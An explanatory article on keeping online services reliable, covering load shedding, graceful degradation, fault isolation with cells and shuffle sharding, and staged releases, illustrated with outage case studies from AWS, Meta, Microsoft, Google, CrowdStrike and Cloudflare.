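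An overloaded service should refuse some work, not just postpone it. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) compares policies for handling language-model requests. A mild policy that treated all types of longer request alike refused none of them, but postponed so many that useful goodput collapsed. Policies that refused some requests did better.

### The newest request first

Most queues serve requests in order of arrival, so during an overload the server works on requests from the clients most likely to have left. Facebook's servers switch to newest-first order when a queue starts to form. In the first example, about 1,000 of the 1,200 requests that arrive each second would then get an answer almost immediately, and the other 200 would stay in the queue until they expired. Combined with CoDel, newest-first order gives those 200 clients an error after a few milliseconds instead of making them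 wait a full second.

Under sustained overload, first-come, first-served order gives nobody a useful answer, so serving the newest requests first is reasonable, even if it seems unfair to those who have waited longest. The bigger problem is that arrival time has nothing to do with importance. When Uber's databases used CoDel with newest-first order, the servers dropped customers' ride requests as readily as background jobs.

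### Who gets refused?

Google labels every request with one of four levels of importance. The highest is for requests whose failure would seriously affect users, and the lowest is for work that can tolerate frequent refusals and occasional complete outages. An overloaded server refuses the lowest level first. Importance is separate from urgency, so urgent requests can have low priority. For example, search suggestions shown as someone types are useless if they arrive late, but Google gives them low priority because people can search without them.

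A request keeps its priority label as it passes from one service to the next. Without a shared scheme, two services may rank the same request differently, and the second may refuse it after the first has already done work on it. Mendiratta's *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix* describes an approach that lets user-initiated requests take capacity from less critical traffic.

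Yanacek considers the load balancer's health check the most important request a server receives, because failing to answer it takes the server out of service. Requests that complete a task should rank above those that begin one. For example, an overloaded shop should favour customers who are paying over those who have just arrived, since abandoning a half-finished checkout wastes the work already done on it.

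Refusing requests at random within one level of importance can leave many pages incomplete when each page needs several requests. If a page needs ten requests and the service refuses one in six, only (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, of pages load completely. If the service instead refuses all requests from one customer in six, 83% of customers get complete pages. Uber's Cinnamon can refuse requests group by group because it combines six levels of importance with 128 groups of users (InfoQ, 2024). A company that does this should change the groups regularly so that the same customers don't lose out every time.

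A service shared by several teams or companies also needs a fair way to divide its capacity. Google gives each internal customer a quota of processor time, so that only those who exceed it get errors when the service is overloaded. In its example, the owner of a service with 10,000 processors promises 13,000 to its four largest customers, assuming that they won't all reach their limits at once. If they do, the quotas alone can't protect anyone, and the service has to fall back on the ranking by importance.

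### Giving up features in order

Graceful degradation means offering a reduced but useful service when the full one isn't possible. The server in the first example could answer all 1,200 requests if it made each one about 17% cheaper. Engineers prepare for this by ranking features in advance. The online shop could give up:

1. Fresh data, by showing stock levels that are a few minutes old.
2. Personalisation, by showing everyone the same bestsellers.
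3. Search depth, by searching only the most popular products.
4. Some writes, by accepting orders but no new reviews.

The right order of steps depends on how much capacity each one saves and how much customers mind it. Choosing the order during an outage is difficult because the engineers are under pressure and can't measure either factor.

Meza, Gowda and colleagues (2023), in *Defcon*, describe the system that Meta uses for Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Developers add a switch, which they call a knob, to each feature that users can do without for a while. With one knob on, for example, Facebook stops using a machine-learning model to rank comments and shows them in order of time. Operators turn on knobs in groups:

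| Level | Intended for | Target saving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Normal operation | None |
| 3 | Small surges, such as New Year's Eve | 5% |
| 2 | Loss of a data-centre region | 10% |
| 1 | Rare emergencies, such as a global outage | 20% |

Knobs on Meta's servers take effect within seconds. Knobs in its phone apps take a couple of minutes with the emergency method, but they also stop the phones from sending some requests.

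Meta tests the knobs on small groups of users and, every three months, on everyone. At level 1, user interactions such as comments and posts fell by 5% across one product, and time spent in the app fell by 11%. But people watched 2.4% more video when one feature's knobs were on. Users noticed the changes and reported more problems than usual during the tests.

On 27 October 2022, demand for Facebook began to rise unexpectedly at about 5 am Pacific time, close to the daily peak. Operators turned on Defcon level 3 at about 6:35 and level 2 at about 7:15. Demand on the servers returned to normal, and the operators restored all features at about 8:00. Meza and colleagues credit Defcon with preventing an outage. That is plausible because load was close to the point at which servers slow down, but nobody can know what would have happened without Defcon.

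When Meta tested level 2 at peak time, with traffic moved away from two data-centre regions, the savings ranged from 2% to 8% in four products and internal services. All four fell short of the general 10% target, although each has its own target. Savings were smaller just after traffic moved because the receiving servers' caches didn't yet contain the right data. A company that relies on savings measured on a normal day will overestimate what it can save in an outage. Knobs also need constant upkeep because their savings change as developers change the code, and some Meta products have hundreds of knobs.

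### Six tested states at Bing

When each service sets its own level of degradation, there can be too many combinations to test. Ten services with three levels each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where services degraded independently. A new feature increased calls to a shared AI model in one data centre that was already near its limit. A traffic spike of less than 10 minutes then overloaded the model's servers, which reduced their own work and stayed available. But the services calling them had no coordinated way to send fewer requests, so delays and errors spread. The share of repeated searches that returned identical results fell from about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

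Microsoft has used HiLO to handle overload in production since 2025. Each type of use has only six states, from normal to heavily degraded, which engineers test in advance. Each state sets the level of every participating service. HiLO collects a load measurement from each service and automatically moves the whole product between states. In more degraded states, Bing may rank fewer documents, use fewer layers of a model or skip the model altogether.

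HiLO handles about two surges a week. Microsoft reports that it keeps the loss on a standard measure of search relevance below 0.5 points, even when load stays above twice its usual peak, compared with a loss of 1.11 points in the earlier incident. The two situations aren't directly comparable, but the case for coordination is convincing because the incident was a failure of coordination. HiLO also reacts automatically, whereas Meta's operators turned on the first knobs more than an hour and a half after the October surge began. However, HiLO is less precise, because it may degrade a service that has spare capacity when the state chosen for the whole product requires it.

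### The case against fallbacks

A fallback uses a different method, such as a second source for an answer, when the usual one fails. This can keep customers from noticing the failure, but Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that it usually makes outages worse, and describes an outage from around 2001.

Amazon's website began showing delivery times next to each product. The data came from a supply-chain database that couldn't handle the website's traffic, so each web server kept a cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up. The web servers waited for it, so the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, and they stopped worldwide. If the web servers hadn't fallen back to querying the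 database, customers would only have lost the delivery times.

Testing one server with a broken cache would not have revealed the danger, because it appeared only when many failed together. Google makes the related point that unused code often doesn't work. Fallback code can contain a bug for years, and by the time it runs, the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* (2022) still gives bypassing a failed cache as an example of what not to do.

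These objections apply most to fallbacks that do more work than the normal method, or that move work to something others depend on. They apply much less to fallbacks that leave something out, since a page without its "customers also bought" panel needs less capacity than a complete one. Defcon's knobs are also alternative code paths, but they reduce work, and Meta runs them regularly. The useful test for any fallback is therefore to ask what would happen if every server used it at once.

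If engineers do need a second source, Amazon recommends using it all the time. A service can query both sources and choose randomly between their answers, so that engineers notice a fault in either during normal operation. Querying both uses more resources, but the load doesn't jump when one source fails. Google suggests keeping a few servers close to overload so that they regularly run in degraded mode.

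Emergency load shedding needs the same practice. In 2016, a bug in YouTube's caching system caused a 15-minute global outage. Walcer and colleagues report that engineers tried a risky load-shedding process that caused a cascading failure instead of fixing the problem. They conclude that the risk of a remedy should be in proportion to the severity of the outage and that engineers should test the remedy beforehand. Google has since increased its testing. The account doesn't explain how the process went wrong, so it is evidence against using untested emergency measures but not against load shedding in general.

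### Continuing on the last known good state

Static stability avoids the need for a fallback. Amazon's *Static stability using Availability Zones* defines a statically stable system as one that keeps working as before when a dependency fails, even if it receives no new information. In EC2, for example, each physical server stores the network rules it needs, so virtual servers already running can still send and receive data if the control plane fails, as they did during the AWS outage of October 2025.

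Systems can prepare for failures by sending data before anyone needs it. AWS delivers security credentials to virtual servers in advance, and they remain valid for many hours, so a short failure of the delivery system has no effect. Facebook's configuration system keeps the old settings if an update is invalid, and alerts an operator.

Capacity can be statically stable too. Suppose a service runs in three separate groups of data centres and must survive the loss of one. The remaining two must carry the whole load, so each group needs enough capacity for half of it. The company therefore pays for 150% of the capacity it normally uses, and each group normally runs at about two-thirds of its limit. Starting extra servers only after a failure would be cheaper, but it relies on the control plane when the control plane is most likely to be impaired.

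### When no answer is better

Maurer considers old settings generally better than errors, which is right for most data. Showing yesterday's bestseller list, for example, does no harm. But old data can be dangerous when it controls access. If a customer changes EC2's network rules to block an attacker while the control plane is down, some servers may continue to apply the old rules. Similarly, a service that relies on a stored list of permissions may admit an employee the company dismissed an hour ago.

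The shop's engineers have to make this choice for each kind of data. If a stock level is old, the shop may sell an item it no longer has, then have to apologize and refund the customer. An old price may cost the shop money on every order. If the order database fails and the page shows an empty list, a customer may think yesterday's purchase didn't go through and buy the same thing again. An error message would be better, because the customer would know the information was missing.

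Limiting the age of the data can reduce the risk. The shop might accept stock levels up to ten minutes old, prices up to one minute old, and permissions only if they are current. If the limit is short, even a brief failure of the source causes an outage. A longer limit makes this less likely, but errors from outdated data can then do harm for longer. Showing when the data was last updated helps people who read it, but not programs that act on it.

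## How can a fault be confined to part of a system?

Load shedding limits how badly a service performs when something goes wrong. Engineers can also limit how many customers are affected by dividing the system in advance. A software bulkhead does this by setting a fixed limit on shared resources, so that one task or dependency can't use them all. The name comes from the walls that divide a ship's hull so that a leak floods only one compartment.

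### Bulkheads inside one program

In the earlier online shop example, calls to a hanging payment service used up all 200 of a web server's threads, and only about 26 of its 100 requests a second succeeded. Suppose the developers allow at most 40 payment calls at a time. At 20 payment calls a second, stuck calls fill those 40 places within two seconds, and the server immediately rejects any more. The other 80 requests a second need only 8 of the remaining 160 threads. Customers still can't pay, but 80 requests a second succeed instead of about 26.

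The server has to refuse the 41st call immediately. If that call waits for a free place, the request that made it keeps its own thread, and the server runs out of threads as before.

By Little's law, a cap of 40 concurrent calls lets the average call take up to two seconds at 20 calls a second, which is 20 times the normal time. A cap of 5 would protect more threads, but the server would start refusing payments once calls averaged a quarter of a second. Even with caps, five dependencies limited to 40 calls each can occupy all 200 threads if they all hang at once, perhaps because they share a database.

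Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* recommends a separate pool of connections or threads for each dependency, and separate pools for critical callers. This uses resources less efficiently, since one pool can't use another's idle threads. A bulkhead also keeps sending calls to a hanging service whenever a thread or connection becomes free. arc42, a guide to software architecture, therefore describes combining it with a circuit breaker, which also reduces the load on the service.

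### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A cap on calls is no help if the payment code crashes the whole program or uses up its memory. Engineers can put a stronger boundary around that code by running it separately. Each row of this table adds protection to the one above:

| Boundary | What it stops | What the parts still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process (a running program with its own memory) | A crash or overwritten memory spreading to other programs | The machine's processor, memory and disk |
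| Container with limits | One program using up the processor or memory | The kernel, the core of the operating system |
| Virtual machine | A kernel crash stopping everything on the machine | The physical machine |
| Separate physical machine | A hardware fault stopping both parts | Power, network and building |

In Microsoft's example, a container may use at most one processor core and 128 mebibytes of memory. Microsoft considers containers a good balance between isolation and overhead. But none of these boundaries stops a component from returning a wrong answer. The pricing routine with the voucher bug would still return €20 instead of €30 if it ran in its own virtual machine.

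### Zones and regions

Cloud companies offer larger fault boundaries. AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. Zones in the same region are up to about 100 km apart, far enough that a fire or flood should hit only one but close enough to copy data between them within a few milliseconds.

Regions are more isolated than zones, and data stays in one region unless the customer copies it. When AWS planned its second region, it considered a global network in which its storage service, S3, would behave as a single system. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) explains that the designers saw a risk that errors would spread between regions and cause large outages.

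Using several zones doesn't protect a service if its parts often call one another across them. On 30 June 2021, a faulty network link disrupted one of the zones used by Slack, the workplace chat service. Users saw errors even though Slack had servers in other zones, because a single user request could trigger hundreds of internal calls, which went to servers in any zone. If a request triggers ten calls and each goes to one of three zones at random, the chance that all ten avoid the faulty zone is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

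Slack spent a year and a half changing its most critical services so that each one communicates only with servers in its own zone. Engineers can now empty a faulty zone by sending new user requests elsewhere, in steps as small as 1%. They can do this before they know what caused the fault, and they aim to move as much traffic as possible within five minutes. The main database is harder to handle this way because only one server at a time accepts changes to a given piece of data.

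A fault confined to one zone can still do widespread harm. In May 2026, overheating affected one of six AWS zones in northern Virginia, but ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reports that it disrupted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for more than five hours. In October, a power fault in one Google Cloud zone in London disrupted the bank Revolut's services across Europe, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026).

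Zones can also fail together. In March 2026, drone strikes badly impaired two of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* quotes AWS's statement that the third zone kept operating, although some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that standard multi-zone recovery plans failed because two zones were lost. In May, cooling problems after lightning shut down equipment in two of Microsoft's Azure zones, according to an outage tracker cited in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

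A company that wants to keep running when a region fails needs a second region and must decide when to copy data to it. If an online shop waits for each order to reach both regions before confirming it, orders take longer and a failure in either region can stop sales. If the shop confirms orders before copying them, it may lose the latest ones when it switches regions. AWS believes most customers can meet their reliability goals within one region.

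### Cells

Zones mainly protect against physical faults. A bad release or a customer who sends too many requests can affect a service in every zone. Cells limit the effect of such faults by dividing customers among complete, independent copies of the service. With ten equal cells, a fault confined to one cell affects 10% of customers.

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* describes a router that reads a partition key, such as the customer number, to work out which cell serves that customer. The simplest method scrambles the customer number with a fixed formula, divides the result by the number of cells and uses the remainder to pick the cell. This spreads customers evenly, but adding an eleventh cell to ten changes the remainder for about 91% of them, so the company has to move their data.

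A two-step method avoids most of these moves. The formula assigns each customer to one of perhaps 10,000 buckets, and a table lists the cell for each bucket. A new eleventh cell takes over about 9% of the buckets, and customers in the other buckets stay where they are. AWS also recommends a table of exceptions, which lets operators move to a separate cell any customer whose requests crash servers.

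All the cells share the router, so a fault there can make every cell unreachable. AWS therefore recommends the "thinnest possible layer", a router that only finds the right cell. Engineers can test such a small program thoroughly. The router should also keep its routing table in memory, so it can keep working when the control plane, which creates cells and moves customers, is down.

Smaller cells reduce the blast radius but usually cost more. Suppose a service needs 100 servers for its traffic, and each cell also keeps two spare servers:

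| Number of cells | Customers in each cell | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 102 |
| 10 | 10% | 120 |
| 50 | 2% | 200 |

Small cells are easier to test at full load, but they leave engineers with more copies to run and update. Each cell must also be large enough for the biggest customer, unless the company splits that customer's work across cells.

Cells don't automatically raise average availability. If each of ten cells fails as often as the undivided service did, there are ten times as many failures, each a tenth of the size. AWS expects an improvement because small cells are easier to test and repair, but it gives no measurements. It asks engineers whether they would prefer a 5% failure rate for all customers or complete failure for 5% of them. If the failures are random, the first is better, since one retry cuts the failure rate to 0.25%. Cells are more valuable against faults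 that would otherwise spread, such as a retry storm or corrupted data.

Cells don't serve as backups for each other. If a cell runs in only one zone and that zone fails, the cell's customers lose service unless the company keeps another copy of the cell elsewhere. For most services, AWS prefers cells that each span several zones.

### Shuffle sharding

Suppose a service has eight servers, and one customer sends a request that crashes any server that processes it. If the customer's program keeps retrying and can reach all eight, it can crash the whole service. If engineers divide the servers into four fixed pairs and assign each customer to one pair, the request crashes only two servers, and a quarter of customers lose service.

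Shuffle sharding gives each customer a random pair, and the pairs may overlap. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* calculates that eight servers can form 28 different pairs:

(8 × 7) / 2 = 28

The poisonous request still crashes two servers, but most other customers have at least one left:

| Servers shared with the sender | Possible pairs | Share of other customers | Servers left |
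|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% | 0 |
| One | 12 | 42.9% | 1 |
| Neither | 15 | 53.6% | 2 |

Only about 1 customer in 28 loses service completely, compared with 1 in 4 under fixed pairs. This result depends on several assumptions:

- **Clients try their other server.** If they don't, half the requests from customers with one server left fail. Across all customers, 25% of requests then fail, the same as with fixed pairs.
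- **The surviving servers have room.** The other six take on extra work, so each server must normally run below about 78% of its capacity. With fixed pairs, the load on the other six doesn't change.
- **The poisonous request stays within its sender's pair.** A load balancer that retries it on any healthy server removes the protection.
- **Only one customer causes trouble at a time.** Two such customers with no servers in common crash four servers, and about 21% of the others lose service.
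- **Any server can serve any customer.** This is harder to arrange when servers store customers' data.

Larger groups give more combinations, but each poisonous request can then crash more servers. There are 70 ways to choose four servers from eight, yet one customer could crash half the service. (AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* gives 56 pairs and 1,680 groups of four because it counts the same servers in a different order as a different group.)

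The method works best with many servers. Route 53, AWS's DNS service, assigns each customer's domain to 4 of 2,048 virtual name servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS makes sure that no two domains share more than two servers. If an attacker floods one domain's four servers, every other domain still has at least two that aren't under attack. Cortex's *Shuffle Sharding* describes the same method in a shared monitoring system, where a single customer could otherwise use up the memory on every server.

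### Containing bad data

Bad data can pass through all of these boundaries if programs don't check what they receive. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) explains that the update needed 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and reading the missing one caused a memory error. CrowdStrike's software ran inside the Windows kernel, so separate processes gave no protection. A check comparing the two numbers could have rejected the update.

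Programs should therefore check data wherever it enters from another component. The shop's payment service, for example, can reject a negative amount or an unknown currency. Such checks can't catch every error. They would miss the voucher bug, because the wrong total it produces looks valid.

Queues need another safeguard. Suppose the shop puts orders in a queue, and one order contains a character that crashes the program that reads it. The queue receives no confirmation, so it delivers the same order to the next copy of the program, which crashes too. Engineers can set a limit of perhaps five deliveries, after which the queue moves the order to a "dead-letter queue" for someone to inspect. The queue has to count the deliveries, because a program would lose its count when it crashed.

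This quarantine can also catch good messages. If the order database is down for ten minutes, every order may fail five times and end up in the dead-letter queue. The program reading the queue should therefore pause when a dependency is down, and count only failures that seem to come from the message itself. Setting a message aside can also cause trouble if later ones depend on it. For example, a cancellation may be processed before its order.

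Stored data needs backups as well as live copies. If an engineer deletes the shop's orders by mistake, the database repeats the deletion on every live copy. A backup survives only if whatever deleted the original can't reach it. The shop could store backups in a separate account with different credentials, and in another region in case of physical damage. It should also keep old backups for longer than a mistake is likely to go unnoticed. If a bug has been corrupting orders for ten days and the shop keeps backups for seven, every backup contains corrupted orders.

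### Why boundaries fail

Parts of a system that look separate may share a dependency that isn't on the architecture diagram. On 2 April 2026, users in London, Tokyo and many other cities lost access to Microsoft 365 for over an hour, although the faulty equipment was in the central United States. Hicks and Collins (2026) found in *Why Localized Failures Go Global* that the local servers still accepted connections, but a shared component behind them didn't respond. They conclude that the reach of a failure depends on what relies on the faulty component, wherever that component is.

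Identity, DNS and configuration systems are often shared in this way. AWS checks permissions separately in each region, but customers in all its ordinary commercial regions depend on northern Virginia to change them. The control plane for Route 53, its DNS service, is there too. An online shop hosted in Ireland that plans to recover by creating a new load balancer needs a new DNS record, so a failure in Virginia could block its recovery. AWS advises customers to create such resources in advance.

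Cells usually share their code too, so a bug triggered by a particular date can affect all of them at once. A configuration change sent to every cell together can do the same.

Failover can spread overload from one partition to another. This happened at Microsoft in November 2026, when its systems redirected traffic to healthy servers worldwide. Suppose three zones each run at 80% of capacity and one fails. If the other two accept all its traffic, each has to run at 120% of capacity, and both may fail. If they accept only as much as they can handle, the service can still answer 83% of requests.

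An AWS outage in northern Virginia on 7 December 2021 shows how a shared system can also hinder repair. AWS (2021) explains that customers' applications run on its main network. A separate internal network hosts monitoring, internal DNS, authorisation and parts of the control plane for EC2, its virtual server service. Networking devices connect the two networks.

At 7:30 am Pacific time, an automatic increase in one service's capacity caused many programs on the internal network to open new connections. The surge overwhelmed the connecting devices. The resulting delays caused more retries, and a hidden bug kept the programs from backing off properly.

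The congestion cut off the monitoring data that engineers needed to find its source. They found DNS errors in the logs and moved the DNS traffic to other paths by 9:28 am, which helped but didn't end the congestion. The tools for deploying fixes also ran on the internal network, so repairs were slow. Customers couldn't reliably open support cases, and AWS had trouble switching its public status page to a standby region. The devices didn't fully recover until 2:22 pm, almost seven hours after the surge began.

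The separation partly worked. Virtual servers already running, existing load balancers and answers to DNS queries were unaffected, and customers mainly had trouble making changes, such as starting new servers. But the trouble starting servers also delayed the recovery of API Gateway, which receives requests for customers' applications. Many of the servers behind it had failed, and AWS's automatic process couldn't replace them until the EC2 control plane began to recover. It was 4:37 pm before API Gateway had largely recovered.

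AWS turned off the automatic scaling that had started the surge, began fixing the retry bug and added protection for the networking devices. It also planned a support system that would run in several regions at once. Slack's control for emptying a zone likewise uses load balancers in other regions to redirect users, so engineers can use it even when the zone is completely offline.

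## How is a faulty change kept from reaching everyone?

Separate cells and regions give little protection if engineers install a faulty change in all of them at once. Engineers therefore release changes in stages, starting with a small part of the system, so they can find a mistake while it affects few customers.

### How many outages come from changes?

Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes but doesn't explain the calculation. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), also from Google, gives a similar figure with a clearer basis. Google's engineers record the trigger of each serious outage on a standard form, and the book summarises a sample of thousands of these reports from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes 31% and hardware only 2%.

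*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) found a lower share, using news stories and public incident reports on 597 outages at 32 internet services. Where the reports gave a cause, upgrades accounted for about 16% and configuration mistakes for about 10%. Much of the difference may come from definitions, since the study counted software bugs separately and many bugs arrive with a new release.

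In Maurer's account of failures at Facebook, incidents were rare at weekends, although traffic stayed about the same. In one six-month period, the only weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees write reviews of their colleagues. Hardware fails as often at Christmas as at any other time, so engineers' own changes probably caused most of the incidents.

### One release, step by step

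Suppose the online shop has 20 web servers, each receiving 100 requests a second, and its developers have rewritten the pricing routine. A staged release could go as follows:

1. Engineers install the new version on one server, the canary, which receives 5% of requests. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.
2. They restart a second server with the old version, to serve as a comparison. Both servers now start with empty caches and receive the same mix of requests, so any difference between them probably comes from the new version.
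3. A program compares the two servers' error rates, response times, memory use and completed orders.
4. The engineers wait for a set time even if the early results are good, because some faults develop slowly.
5. They extend the release to five servers, then to one zone, then to the rest, and repeat the comparison at each stage.
6. If the new version does worse by more than a set margin, the release program stops and reinstalls the old one. This return to an earlier version is a rollback.

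If the new version handles 5% of the shop's orders and breaks every checkout, and the program detects this after five minutes, the shop loses as many orders as it would in 15 seconds of complete downtime.

A canary can still harm everyone if it shares a database with the other servers. A rollback removes the faulty program, but not the wrong totals it has written into customers' orders. The old version must also be able to read whatever the new one wrote, so developers split a change to the format of stored data into several releases. They add the new field, write to both the old and new fields for a while, switch to reading the new one, and delete the old one only when no running program uses it.

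### How many requests does a canary need?

Suppose the new version breaks one request in 1,000 at random. The chance that at least one of n canary requests fails is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 3,000 requests, which the shop's canary receives in 30 seconds.

One failed request is good evidence of a fault only if requests otherwise never fail. If some fail anyway, the program has to detect a small increase in failures, which takes far more data. This table gives the number of requests that the canary and the comparison server each need for a 95% chance of detecting the fault. In the last two rows, the program also wrongly halts 5% of good releases.

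| Requests that fail anyway | Requests needed per server | Time at 100 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 30 seconds |
| 0.1% | 32,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 230,000 | 38 minutes |

False alarms add up when the program checks many measurements. With 20 independent measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it would halt 64% of good releases. Engineers can require stronger evidence for each measurement, but the canary then needs even more requests.

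The formula also assumes that each request is a separate chance to find the fault. Suppose the fault instead affects one customer in 1,000, and the canary's 3,000 requests come from only 100 customers. The chance that those 100 include an affected customer is less than 10%.

Running the canary for longer exposes some faults. If a program loses 50 megabytes of memory an hour on a server with 2 gigabytes to spare, it will run for 40 hours before it fails. But waiting doesn't help if the conditions that trigger a fault never occur on the canary. Microsoft's gateway defect, which needed an unusual load and did most harm on newer machines, passed a staged release lasting several weeks. Engineers can improve their chances of catching such faults by including every type of hardware among the canaries and sending them extra traffic, though they have to guess which conditions matter.

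### Feature flags and configuration

A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program is running. The shop's developers can install the new pricing routine everywhere with its flag off, then turn it on for employees, then for 1% of customers, and gradually for everyone. If something goes wrong, they can turn the flag off without reinstalling anything, so the flag also works as a kill switch. The drawback is that ten flags allow 1,024 combinations and nobody tests them all, so developers should delete flags they no longer need.

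Changing a flag is a configuration change, and it can do as much harm as new code because a new setting can make a program run code it has never run before. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter that all of Google's Gemini AI models use caused errors for almost two hours. According to Google Cloud (2026), monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, but they needed another 101 minutes to roll back the change, add capacity and restore service fully. Detecting faults quickly therefore doesn't remove the need to release changes in stages.

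### CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike's security software watches Windows computers for attacks. The company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But when it released files describing new attack methods, every customer got them at once. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it released the file that needed a 21st input, which the program didn't supply, and computers began to crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected.

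CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis (2024) traces the mismatch to February. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. CrowdStrike's validation tool was also written as if the program supplied 21 inputs, so it approved the July file. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so people had to delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs, started releasing these files in stages and given customers control over when they receive them.

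At Google Cloud, the Service Control program checks whether requests are within customers' quotas and follow other policies. In May 2025, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the faulty part never ran during this rollout, because only a particular policy change could trigger it. On 12 June at about 10:45 am Pacific time, such a change entered the database with some fields blank and was copied around the world within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle the blank fields, so it crashed repeatedly in every region.

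The new code that Google blamed for the outage had no feature flag. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, where engineers test changes before release. That probably depends on whether anyone would have tested a policy with blank fields.

The code had a kill switch, which engineers applied everywhere within about 40 minutes. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces Google's preliminary timeline, in which all regions but one recovered by 12:48 pm. The last region, in Iowa, took another hour because the restarting servers all read the same database at once, without jitter (random delays), and overloaded it. Google promised to send such data out gradually, leave new features off by default in critical programs and let requests through when a quota check fails.

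Cloudflare delivers web pages for other companies and filters out attacks. Every few minutes, its machines receive a new file listing the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces this file. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the change made the database return duplicate entries. The file grew from about 60 traits to more than the 200 that Cloudflare's traffic program could accept. The program crashed, and within about 25 minutes of the database change, websites around the world were showing error pages.

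Engineers were applying the permission change gradually, to one part of the database at a time. But every five minutes the database produced a new file that went to every machine, and the file was bad if it came from a part that had already been changed. The whole network therefore recovered and failed again several times. This made engineers suspect an attack, especially as Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to fail too. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had restored most traffic by 14:30. Making the database change gradually had made the fault harder to diagnose, because the resulting files still went to every machine at once.

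An older version of the traffic program kept running, but it gave every request the score of a bot, so customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors. Preventing a crash isn't enough if the program then continues with wrong data.

All three companies released their programs in stages but sent the data that triggered the failure everywhere at once. In each case, the first machines to use the data would have crashed almost immediately, so even a few minutes between stages would probably have prevented a global outage. The programs also needed to respond safely to data they couldn't use, such as by keeping the previous version.

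### Cloudflare's programme to fail small

Another Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that engineers changed a security tool in data centres in hundreds of cities at once while trying to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. New programs had to pass several checks before serving traffic worldwide, but configuration changes did not.

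The company then put reliability work ahead of everything else. It built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically. If a program receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one where possible. If there isn't one, the program either blocks traffic or lets it through without the feature, depending on which its engineers consider safer.

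Cloudflare also began running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. For example, changes to its service for running customers' code go first to the copy for free customers. Cloudflare reports more than 50 releases of this service in one week of spring 2026. Releasing to free customers first limits the harm to paying customers, but the early stages can't test a feature that large companies rely on if free customers don't use it.

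The outages had also shown that engineers could lose access to their repair tools, because the tools ran on Cloudflare's network. The company set up backup access for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 employees in April 2026.

Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. The claim is plausible, but it concerns faults the company already understood, and the announcement includes no figures for outages before and after the programme. An outage on 20 February 2026, during the programme, is more informative. Cloudflare (2026) traces it to one of the programme's own changes, which automated the removal of internet addresses that customers bring to the network. The new code withdrew addresses that customers were still using, but because it did so gradually, it affected only 25% of the address blocks customers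 had brought.

### Did hurried patches cause the outages of November 2026?

A patch is a change that repairs a fault, often a security vulnerability. AI tools now find vulnerabilities faster than many organisations can test the patches. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys, cited in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that Bank of America has 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

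Even careful engineers will cause more outages if they make more changes. Suppose each patch is a separate change with a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs 60 patches in a month has about a 6% chance of at least one outage. If it installs 1,200, the chance is about 70%.

Several prominent organisations had outages that month, and US officials blamed patching for some of them. The evidence varies from case to case.

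JPMorgan Chase attributed hours of slow transactions on 16 November to a software bug in its internal hardware systems. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites, second-hand, an FBI official who traced the disruption to a software release that morning. A faulty change is therefore the likely cause. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the "banking outages", but it isn't clear that the JPMorgan release was a security patch.

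Customers of Bank of America and Wells Fargo also reported trouble. According to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*, JPMorgan said other banks' transactions slowed only when they involved Chase. One bank's failure probably spread through a shared payment network, rather than several banks making the same mistake.

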